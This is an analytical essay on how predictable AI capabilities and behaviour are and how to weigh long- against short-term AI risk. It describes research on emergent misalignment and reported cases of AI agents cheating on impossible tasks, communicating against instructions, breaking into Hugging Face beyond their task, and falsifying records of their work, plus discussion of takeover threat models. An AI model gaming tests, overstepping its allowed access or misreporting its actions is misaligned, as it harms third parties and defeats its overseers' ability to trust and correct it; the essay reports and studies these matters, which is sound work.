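Whether a trend looks straight also depends on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that AI capability has no unit like the degree Celsius, which always measures the same amount of warming. One more point on a benchmark may reflect a trivial gain or a huge one, so the index can't show whether AI is improving steadily or explosively. The forecasts are still useful, because people can check whether the next model gets the score they expected.

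### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, uses a unit that is easier to picture, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the unit, METR timed people on a set of software tasks and gave the same tasks to models. It found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. When METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models in January on a revised set of tasks, most of the results fell within the earlier margins of error, but the estimated doubling time since 2024 was 89 days.

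The gap between those two figures matters for planning. Suppose a model can do tasks that take a person one hour. If that horizon doubles every seven months, it reaches about 11 hours after two years. If it doubles every 89 days, it reaches nearly 300 hours, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. Both rates come from the same organization's measurements, and the main difference is the year the trend starts.

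Measurements of the most capable models have become less precise. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model released in February, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR had too few failures to tell where its limit lay. A forecaster could draw the trend line to almost any point in that range, so growth could look faster or slower by chance. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again concluded that capabilities were becoming harder to measure as they improved.

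Critics have also questioned what the horizon measures. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that success half the time is a low standard and that the tasks cover only software. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, complains that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. He also notes, as METR acknowledged, that a computer scores the tasks automatically, no other agents interfere, and few tasks penalize mistakes. These are serious objections to the claim that a model with a 12-hour horizon can do 12 hours of anyone's job. They matter less for the trend, which depends on comparing models on the same tasks.

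The index and the horizon largely agree, although the index rises in a straight line and the horizon grows exponentially. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives a rule of thumb that five points on Epoch AI's index correspond to one doubling of the horizon at 80 per cent success. If the index rises 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every four months.

### Sudden gains on single tests

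Scores on single tests rise much less smoothly than averages. In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle environments that people can solve, and the top AI model scored about 0.5 per cent. In September the foundation scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 62.7 per cent on the standard version of the test. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that, over a similar period, the best models went from struggling with the strategy video game *Slay the Spire* to winning more than 90 per cent of their runs at the basic difficulty.

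Some of that speed comes from the limits of the scoring scale. A score can't go below zero or above 100, so a steadily improving model's scores barely change at first, then rise quickly, then level off. The ten-step task shows the same pattern. Also, a steep rise is a failed prediction only if somebody had predicted a slower one. The foundation designed ARC-AGI-3 to be hard for AI, which is different from forecasting how long it would stay hard.

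Still, it would have been hard to predict which tests AI would pass. Mantell and Stewart also describe how Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles, to see whether AI could take over the organization's jobs, and found that it could not yet. Many people would have guessed that a short article would be easier for a language model than a long strategy game.

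### Test scores and paid work

OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI completes real research tasks inside each company. According to Naam, AI completes tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI 80 per cent of the time, after he adjusted OpenAI's figure for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on the index and METR's trend are 41 times higher than Google's figure and 33 times higher than OpenAI's. The gap had been widening, and he concludes that the famous charts are badly misleading about the level and growth of AI's abilities.

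Part of the gap comes from how people time the tasks. METR's times reflect a generally skilled programmer, and a specialist who already knows the code might be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for a tenfold difference would shrink a 33-fold gap to about threefold, which is still a large error for anyone deciding how much work to give AI.

The success rate matters even more. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two- to four-hour tasks (measured by how long they take a person) that its agents completed rose from 23 to 46 per cent. This suggests that the agents probably succeed half the time on tasks close to two hours long, many times the 16-minute length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time. The two-hour figure might matter to a manager who can check the results and discard the failures, but the 16-minute figure is more useful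 to one who needs the work to be right without checking it.

Success also varied greatly with the kind of work. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, 35 per cent of those that involved starting the training, and 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code to run finished models for users. These figures come from the company that sells the agents, though they are not especially flattering. The success rate on the longer tasks doubled in seven months, so Naam is right about the level of performance, but his claim should not be read as evidence that progress had stopped. Predicting the effect on jobs or research would require knowing both the trend and a good deal about the work.

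### A change of pace inside Anthropic

If AI helps to develop better AI, past trends may no longer predict future progress. METR's staff investigated this at Anthropic from August to October 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could lie between 1.3 and 3 once other uncertainties were taken into account.

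The result surprised some well-informed people. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been describing such an acceleration for some time. Outsiders had reasonably discounted those statements, since the companies benefit from seeming far ahead.

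It is hard to know how much to conclude from this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the gain, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs seemed to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, was confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause.

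The disagreement about causes matters for forecasts. If more spending explains most of the acceleration, the acceleration should fade when money runs short. If AI's own contribution explains it, each improvement may help produce the next, and the pace could keep rising. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but Infobae reports that METR's staff changed their minds about possible bottlenecks several times during the investigation and were not confident in that conclusion.

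### How the forecasters did

There is some evidence for the complaint, quoted in the previous section, that experts keep expecting dangerous capabilities to arrive later than they do. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In 2026 it reported that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress, judging by recent benchmark results.

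The best-known detailed forecast was wrong in the other direction. In 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development within a few years. The group graded its predictions in February and July 2026, and both times found that events were running behind the scenario. Naam sees a larger gap. He says the original forecast had AI completing, by the end of 2026, software tasks that take a person months, which is more than 100 times the length that AI reliably manages in real work. The group had warned that the task lengths AI can manage might differ between tests and real work, and it has since revised its forecasts.

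The same scenario can also look too cautious. Mowshowitz calculates that a doubling of the pace of AI research puts Anthropic several months ahead of the scenario. He and Naam are measuring different things. AI may be speeding up research at one company even though it can't reliably finish long tasks alone, because researchers can use it as an assistant and correct its mistakes.

Making every predicted date earlier would not correct all of these errors. An organization that relied on the expert panel would have prepared too late, and one that relied on *AI 2027* would have prepared for some things too early. If the capability is dangerous, preparing too early usually does less harm than preparing too late, but it still uses up money and credibility.

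### Forecasts of AGI

Forecasts of when AGI will arrive differ by decades, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. The Forecasting Research Institute uses a demanding definition, under which AI must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is not mainly physical. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree AGI existed before 2100. Assuming this would happen, experts gave a median date of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

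Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has questions on two weaker standards. In July 2026 its users expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. Both standards require a single system that passes a list of tests, but the second list is harder and includes assembling a model car. Much the same people made both forecasts, so the four-year gap comes from the change in definition.

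Others ask when AI will be able to do AI research, rather than when it will have general ability. OpenAI is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though this is a company target rather than a neutral forecast. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation from METR's findings puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates may be wrong or a bottleneck may appear. A system could meet that standard but not the institute's definition, which covers many occupations besides designing AI models.

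Definitions explain only part of the spread. People who expect AI to speed up its own development have reason to expect the other abilities soon afterwards, while people who think real work will remain much harder than benchmarks do not. The available data don't settle which view is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats three paths to 2030 as plausible: progress slows or levels off, continues at about its present rate, or accelerates dramatically as AI speeds up research. This range fairly reflects the uncertainty, but it covers nearly everything a government might have to prepare for.

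### Which kind of unpredictability the record supports

People may mean any of four things when they call AI unpredictable. The record best supports the claim that nobody can reliably say when a particular capability will arrive, though the size of the error depends on the period. November 2026 is five months after the last model in Epoch AI's trend, and the interval for that month corresponds to an error of about three months on the late side and five on the early side. A trend extended across the switch to reasoning models would have been off by about three years. A safety team could use the index to plan for the next few months, but should assume that developers may find a better method beyond that.

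The claim that nobody can predict *which* capabilities will arrive has less support. People had usually imagined a capability, such as hacking, mathematics or software engineering, long before a model gained it, and often someone had already written a test for it. But this evidence is biased, because benchmarks cover only the skills that someone thought to test. They can't show how often models gain skills that nobody had thought of, for which no safeguards would be in place.

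There is also no good evidence that the growth of capabilities becomes less predictable as the technology matures. Epoch AI's margin of error was about 9 points wide for GPT-4 in 2023 and about 6 for Claude Fable 5 in 2026. METR's measurements have become less precise, but mainly because its tasks are now too easy for the best models, and harder tasks could make them more precise again. If AI starts to direct most of its own development, past trends may become a much worse guide, and the findings from Anthropic are a reason to watch for that.

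## How well the behaviour of new systems has been predicted

Developers can't predict how an AI system will behave from its capabilities alone. They have often known which kinds of misbehaviour to expect, such as cheating on a test, but have misjudged how far it would go and which training would produce it.

### Training situations and real ones

Developers can predict a model's average loss partly because they measure it on text similar to the training data. They don't have that advantage when predicting behaviour, because they reward good conduct in a limited set of situations during training and people then use the model in others.

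Different habits can earn the same rewards, as they did for the program that hoarded keys. If a developer rewards a model whenever its code passes a set of checks, the model may learn to write working code, or it may learn to do whatever makes the checks pass. Nobody can tell these habits apart while the tasks are possible and the checks are sound. On an impossible task, a model that learned to write working code will fail, while one that learned to satisfy the checks may look for a way to cheat.

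Testers can easily miss rare misconduct, just as they can miss a weak ability. If a tester tries 1,000 situations and sees nothing wrong, the model could still misbehave 0.3 per cent of the time, because such a model would pass all 1,000 tests about once in twenty attempts (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). At that rate, it would misbehave about 3,000 times in a million tasks. Even this estimate assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use.

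### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security flaws that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. When asked about other subjects, the model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or lied about facts, although the examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. "Emergent" here means that the bad conduct spreads beyond the training task, not that it appears only in larger models.

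*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misconduct depended heavily on the questions. It was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards because they produced interesting behaviour, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better guide to how far the misconduct had spread.

The team's controls helped narrow down the cause. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, so fine-tuning on programming was not enough by itself. The effect also didn't appear when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which suggests that deceiving an unsuspecting user mattered more than the flaws in the code.

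Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Correct advice on the same subjects didn't cause it. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice first suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, so skimming the data may not be enough to find the harmful examples.

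They also used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and receives only a score for each. Rewarding wrong answers was enough to make models broadly misaligned. Rewarding models for cheating on real programming tasks had a narrower effect. These models deceived more and sabotaged oversight more, but did not become generally malicious. That result came a year before OpenAI's agents did something similar on a much larger scale.

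### Explaining the effect and predicting it

Wang and colleagues explain the effect in terms of "personas". A model that learns from human writing has to predict the words of many kinds of people, including villains. Fine-tuning on harmful answers may strengthen its internal representation of a villain, which then affects its answers on every subject. To test this, they found a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they associated with a toxic persona. Adding the pattern to the ordinary model made it misaligned, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed the misaligned behaviour.

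This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, and others have since found similar patterns elsewhere. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four models with public weights and produced misalignment rates of up to 62 per cent by strengthening single patterns. They searched a million web documents for the likely origin of these patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

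The explanation is still disputed. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes rival accounts based on the intentions the examples imply and on the training process itself. Researchers have supported each account with different models and data, so nobody has tested them properly against one another.

A good explanation of the effect should help people predict it before it does harm, and there are some early signs of this. Wang and colleagues could sometimes detect the toxic persona before their ordinary tests showed any misconduct. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicted how well it behaved on particular questions afterwards. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack.

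The effects of corrective training are also hard to predict. Wang and colleagues removed the misalignment caused by insecure code with about 200 harmless examples. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery when they trained a model on bad financial advice and then on good advice. However, the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again. A developer who knew only that the new examples were harmless would have overestimated their effect.

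Schreiber and Goldstein found that in five of the seven training runs that produced emergent misalignment, they could stop training before it appeared and keep at least 90 per cent of what the model had learned about its task. A developer still has to test for the right kind of misconduct to know when to stop.

Ordinary tests can miss this kind of misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20 per cent of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model behaved well when they told it they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when they said they were on a fishing trip. They also trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless conversations. Even when 90 per cent of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4 per cent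 of the time, but the rate rose to 25 per cent when the requested format resembled the code. They found some misalignment of this kind in the "educational" case too, in the newer GPT-4.1.

All these researchers deliberately trained models on bad examples, so the rates of bad behaviour they found are weak evidence of how often a careful developer would create the problem by accident. Their results show that developers can't assume training on one subject will affect a model's behaviour only on that subject, and that a model with a clean score on standard questions may still have the problem.

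### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR's investigators had unusually good access, including some 1,300 transcripts, but they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

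Much of the trouble began with tasks that the agents couldn't complete. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon got the answers by cheating, but assumed the automated scorer would also check how they had found them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

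OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores. Someone who knew that the agents were trying to score well, and exactly how OpenAI scored them, would have expected them to submit the answers and stop. To predict the attack, that person would also have needed to know what the agents wrongly believed about the scorer. A chess program's victory is easier to predict because the program has the correct rules.

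The number of agents also mattered. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them. If each of 30,000 agents had a one in 10,000 chance of finding a way to communicate, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 95 per cent, and the others could then use what it had found. A test of a few hundred agents would probably not have revealed this. The agents also influenced one another. One stopped because the next step was outside its task, then continued after another agent told it to go ahead, but others refused to take part after reading similar messages.

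OpenAI could still have foreseen a good deal. OpenAI's account lists cheating for reward as a main cause, and researchers had known about such cheating for at least a decade. Its staff later found in training records that complex cheating and unauthorized communication had increased during a training run that contributed to the main model. In late May, one team had noticed agents leaving messages and gaining forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed and failed to act on.

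OpenAI believes that the monitoring system it had by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The company made this judgement after it knew what to look for, so the claim deserves some caution. Even so, some of the behaviour that looked unpredictable could have been anticipated from information the company already had but didn't use.

Even well-informed people were surprised. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, listed five things she had misjudged when she began. She had expected a few separate escapes, had assumed that the agents wanted the answers, and had not expected them to risk their own scores to help the group. She was also surprised by how much effort they put into falsifying records. About 7 per cent of the transcripts METR examined contained small falsifications of what an agent had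 done.

Business Standard reported in August 2026 that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, had recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by AI agents in 122 test runs. All 19 occurred in 10 of the runs, so about 8 per cent of runs were affected. At that rate, a tester who tried only ten runs would have about a 43 per cent chance of seeing no unsanctioned action.

### Early signs or badly run tests

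Cotra sees the break-in as an early sign of what more capable systems will do. Six months earlier, the typical publicly known case was a single agent that altered a test or found an answer file. In July, more than 1,000 agents worked together for days and tried to hide their cheating. She felt this was more than halfway to an AI takeover that starts with agents gaining control of the company that makes them. She also expected frontier agents would probably be able to run secretly inside an AI company within six months. Big Technology more cautiously calls the incident a glimpse of the danger.

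"More than halfway" is hard to assess because nobody has a scale for the distance to a takeover, and the comparison with earlier cases depends on what companies chose to disclose. Cotra's stronger point is that the agents had already done several things a takeover would require, such as dividing up work and acting against their instructions. But they did these things in pursuit of a test score, which is a much more limited goal than lasting control.

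Breakthrough Journal argues that the agents used tactics they had learned in training, because undetected cheating had earned rewards. OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks and enormous computing budgets in a poorly secured environment, with its usual safeguards switched off. The essay compares such tests to test flights, in which engineers push a prototype to its limits to see what fails. According to the essay, there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards.

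OpenAI's findings support much of this. When OpenAI repeated the hacking test with the instructions and software that surround its public ChatGPT models, the agents' tendency to compromise computer systems fell more than a hundredfold. Their behaviour therefore depended heavily on the test conditions, and July's rate would be a very poor estimate of the rate for ordinary customers.

The test-flight comparison is weaker, because engineers try to keep prototypes away from bystanders, and Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The tactics are also easier to explain by training in hindsight than they were to predict. OpenAI designed the rewards and still didn't recognize what its agents were learning until after the break-in. If training can teach a habit without the developer noticing, that is a reason to worry about the next model too.

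METR found transcripts in which agents recognized that the attack was outside their task and joined it anyway. These transcripts contradict an earlier account in Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that the models might not have regarded their work as cheating and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The two readings are compatible on most of the facts but differ on what would happen if more capable agents had solvable tasks, secure test environments and normal safeguards. If serious incidents became very rare under those conditions, the sceptics would be largely right, but if incidents continued, poor testing could no longer be the main explanation.

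### A test that stopped a release

Tests sometimes find bad behaviour before a system is released. In September 2026, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what its users authorized.

Testing before release succeeded here, though OpenAI discovered the problem only after building the model. A developer that can't predict a model's behaviour before training may still be able to measure it before customers use the model, which is often enough to protect them. But harm can occur during the tests themselves, as it did in July during an internal evaluation of a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

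One shelved release also can't show how often tests succeed, because we would need to know how many models passed and later misbehaved in ways the tests should have caught. Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that some would pass because the test prompts didn't contain the trigger for the misbehaviour, such as a mention of fish.

### Whether behaviour becomes less predictable as systems mature

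Studies of emergent misalignment have produced conflicting results on whether larger models are more susceptible. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each, and compared them with copies trained on secure code. Susceptibility rose with size across the models tested (a correlation of 0.67), and the only two models that became misaligned both times had more than 200 billion parameters each. Three others became misaligned in only one run, although only the random settings had changed. In those three models, chance could decide the result even when researchers knew the training data and method.

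Domingues and colleagues compared eight open models on 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship between a model's size and how badly it was affected. The worst affected had 14 billion parameters, and the two newest, with 27 and 31 billion, were the least affected. The researchers suspect that their fine-tuning method reached less of the 27-billion-parameter model, rather than that newer models are more robust, though that remains possible. They trained each combination only once, so they couldn't measure how much results varied by chance. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports misalignment rates above 40 per cent in a model with 7 billion parameters after training on wrong advice. Small models can therefore be affected too, and the threshold of 200 billion may apply only to insecure code or to one way of measuring the effect.

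These studies measure how easily models go wrong, not how hard it is to predict that they will. A model that always cheats on impossible tasks behaves badly but predictably. Cheating by AI agents could therefore become more common and better understood at the same time.

Agents may surprise developers more than chatbots do, because an agent that works for days can reach situations far from anything in its training, while a chatbot that answers one question is much less likely to. OpenAI found that the agents that drove the July incident used an enormous amount of reasoning, and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. As agents take on longer tasks, developers will have to predict their behaviour in a wider range of situations. But developers can now read much of an agent's written reasoning and measure patterns inside the model, neither of which they could do well with earlier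 systems.

To settle the question, researchers would need to give successive models the same tasks under the same safeguards, record their predictions for each model, and compare them with the results. A list of incidents can't replace this, because companies run far more agents than they used to and outsiders seldom learn how many runs ended without trouble. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out whether misconduct came from particular training runs or appeared suddenly. If it came from identifiable rewards, developers could look for the same rewards in the next model's training.

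The July break-in, in which the agents obtained some private data, was a short-term harm, but it is also evidence about long-term risk because the same causes could operate in much more capable systems. A future system that runs a factory or a power grid might also face an impossible instruction, misunderstand how people will judge its work, or follow another agent's bad advice. The break-in showed that these causes can lead to an attack nobody ordered. It provided much less evidence about whether a system would pursue power for its own sake, or whether people would be unable to stop it. OpenAI stopped these agents about eleven days after they began communicating in the July tests.

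## Arguments for ranking one kind of risk above the other

Everyone agrees that human extinction would be worse than a biased welfare algorithm, but people disagree about which risk should get the next grant, law or year of a researcher's time. In most of the arguments, long-term risk means extinction, or an equally permanent loss, from AI much more advanced than today's, and short-term risk means harm from systems people already use.

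### Expected loss

The best-known argument for putting long-term risk first is that people should set priorities by expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Extinction would be such a large loss that slightly lowering its probability may do more good than eliminating a smaller harm.

Suppose a funder can pay for only one of two projects. One would cut the probability of human extinction by a hundredth of itself, so that a risk of 5 per cent became 4.95 per cent. The other would certainly save 10,000 lives, perhaps by correcting faulty hospital software. With 8 billion people alive, the expected number of lives that the extinction project saves is

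*p* × 0.01 × 8,000,000,000

where *p* is the probability of extinction. If *p* is 5 per cent, the project saves 4 million lives in expectation, 400 times as many as the hospital project. If *p* is 0.001 per cent, it saves 800, and the hospital project is much better. The ranking flips at 0.0125 per cent, or one chance in 8,000.

The ranking depends on the probability of extinction, which is the number people know least about. Nobody can look it up, whereas the funder can look up the world's population and test the hospital software.

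Averaging rival estimates doesn't solve the problem. If the funder thinks 5 per cent and 0.001 per cent are equally likely to be right, the extinction project saves about 2 million lives in expectation, nearly all of them because of the higher estimate. A defender can answer that people also insure their houses against fires they don't expect. But insurers have records of how often houses burn down, and there are no such records for human extinction. A funder who acts on any large enough estimate may end up paying to prevent whichever threat someone describes most alarmingly.

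Extinction would also be irreversible. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war, and Bostrom and Ord take a similar view. With today's population, the larger war would kill only 80 million more people than the smaller one, an increase of about 1 per cent. The larger war can be so much worse only if the loss includes the people who would have lived later, or what humanity might have achieved.

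Someone who leaves out those losses can still fear irreversible harm. But present harms can also be irreversible, such as a patient's death from a wrong dose caused by faulty hospital software.

### Why the estimates differ so much

For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views to find out why informed people disagree about the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group, all specialists in relevant fields, put it at 20 per cent. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent.

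The Forecasting Research Institute recruited the 11 people in each group because they disagreed strongly, so the figures don't show what specialists or superforecasters think in general. The exercise also took place in April and May 2023, before most of the progress and all of the incidents described in earlier sections.

According to Best of AI's *Why can't anyone agree on how dangerous AI will be?* (2024), which summarizes a Vox article, neither group changed its view much after hearing the other side. They disagreed about AI's long-term future and about who bears the burden of proof. A sceptic might point out that humanity has survived every earlier technology and ask for strong evidence that AI is different, while a worried person might assume that building something smarter than people is dangerous until shown to be safe. The two could agree on every fact about today's models and still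 give very different probabilities.

Part of the disagreement is about when a catastrophe might happen. *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), 80,000 Hours' introduction to an interview with the economist Ezra Karger, concludes that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within the next 1,000 years. Someone who expects the danger in 2700 has good reason to leave most of the work of preventing it to later generations.

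The table applies the two groups' estimates to the extinction project. It counts every existential catastrophe as killing everyone, which overstates deaths. The last column is for a less effective project.

| Probability of extinction | Lives saved if the project cuts the risk by 1/100 | Lives saved if it cuts the risk by 1/10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (worried group) | 16 million | 160,000 |
| 5% | 4 million | 40,000 |
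| 0.12% (sceptics) | 96,000 | 960 |
| 0.0125% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.001% | 800 | 8 |

If the project cuts the risk of extinction by a hundredth, it is a better choice than saving 10,000 people, even on the sceptics' estimate. But a hundredth is generous for a single project. If the project cuts the risk by only one ten-thousandth, it is the better choice only when the probability of extinction is above 1.25 per cent, and the two groups should choose differently. Nobody has measured how much any safety project lowers the risk of extinction, so a funder has to guess the project's effectiveness as well as the probability of extinction.

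### What future generations add

Longtermism is the view that the effects of our actions on the far future are a key moral priority. It makes the expected-loss argument far stronger by counting people who haven't been born. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom supposed that the Earth could support a billion people for another billion years. If each lives for about a century, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives. Cutting the risk of losing them by one millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation.

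With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, the funder's ranking would reverse at a probability of one in 10 billion. Hardly any estimate of extinction risk is that low, so the argument would favour the extinction project whatever the evidence showed. A longtermist may accept that result because so much is at stake, while a critic may suspect an arithmetic mistake.

Thorstad, whose doubts about power-seeking AI appeared earlier, has identified several such mistakes, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), and *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024). One is to forget that humanity would still face other dangers after surviving this one. Suppose every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*, and a century of human life has the value *v*. If people get through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is

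*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v*/*r*

For example, if the risk *r* is 20 per cent a century, the total, *v*/*r*, is worth five centuries. A project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so its value is *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. The risk cancels out because a higher risk gives the project more to prevent but also makes the future shorter.

If about 10 billion people live in each century, cutting this century's risk by a hundredth is worth 100 million lives. That is still far more than 10,000, but it is 50,000 times less than the figure from combining Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives with a 5 per cent risk. The value is also proportional to the project's effect, so a project that cut the risk by one part in 10 million would be worth only 1,000 lives.

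Another mistake is to count the value of the whole future as the benefit of surviving one century. A billion years is 10 million centuries. For humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century would have to be below about two in a million. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put this century's existential risk from all causes at one in six. Later generations would have to make the world vastly safer to reach that average, and today's funder can't take credit for all their work. Thorstad adds that the future population may be much smaller than the planet could support, since people may choose to have few children.

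Ord answers that humanity is living through an unusually dangerous period and could become much safer if it survives. Suppose this century's risk is 5 per cent and every later century's is 0.001 per cent. Cutting this century's risk by a hundredth, to 4.95 per cent, is then worth 50 centuries of human life, or 500 billion lives. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a steep and lasting fall in risk. The astronomical figures depend on that fall as much as on any claim about AI, and we can't learn whether the fall will happen by studying AI alone.

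### Prevention without longtermism

People can favour preventing catastrophes without accepting any of these claims about the far future. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023) that the cost-benefit analysis governments already use would justify spending much more on prevention. For example, officials decide whether a safer road is worth its cost by estimating how many lives it would save and valuing each life in money, at roughly $10 million in the United States.

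Suppose a programme would cut the chance of a catastrophe that kills every American in the next decade from 0.1 per cent to 0.09 per cent. In a population of 340 million, that would save 34,000 lives in expectation, worth $340 billion at $10 million per life. The government could justify spending up to that amount without counting foreigners or anyone not yet born. If the original risk were 0.001 per cent and the programme cut it by a tenth, the benefit would be $3.4 billion. The programme's value therefore depends heavily on the probability, but even $3.4 billion would pay for a large research programme.

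The date of the harm matters more in ordinary cost-benefit analysis than to most longtermists, because officials usually give later benefits less weight. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life saved in 50 years counts about 23 per cent as much as a life saved now. The extinction project's 4 million expected lives would then count as about 900,000.

Pandemics show that this approach works well when the evidence is good, but that governments may still do little in response. The newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which likens AI's expected importance to that of the industrial revolution, cites a 2019 international report warning that a respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people and destroy nearly 5 per cent of the world economy. Adequate preparation would have cost most countries $1 to $2 per person a year.

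At $2 per person, the world would pay about $16 billion a year for preparation. If such a pandemic had a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected economic loss would be roughly $40 billion a year. Preparation would pay for itself if it prevented two-fifths of that loss, even without counting lives saved. According to the newsletter, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations since 2009, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations, and even after COVID-19 they provided only a fraction of the money needed.

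The newsletter's writers accept this reasoning for biological risks but strongly reject its extension to longtermism and existential risk from AI. They want evidence for each step from cause to harm, and regard the existential scenarios as speculative. The distinction is reasonable because researchers know how viruses spread and can study past pandemics. Even so, the writers think swarms of AI agents might take over the internet, and they want researchers to study that danger.

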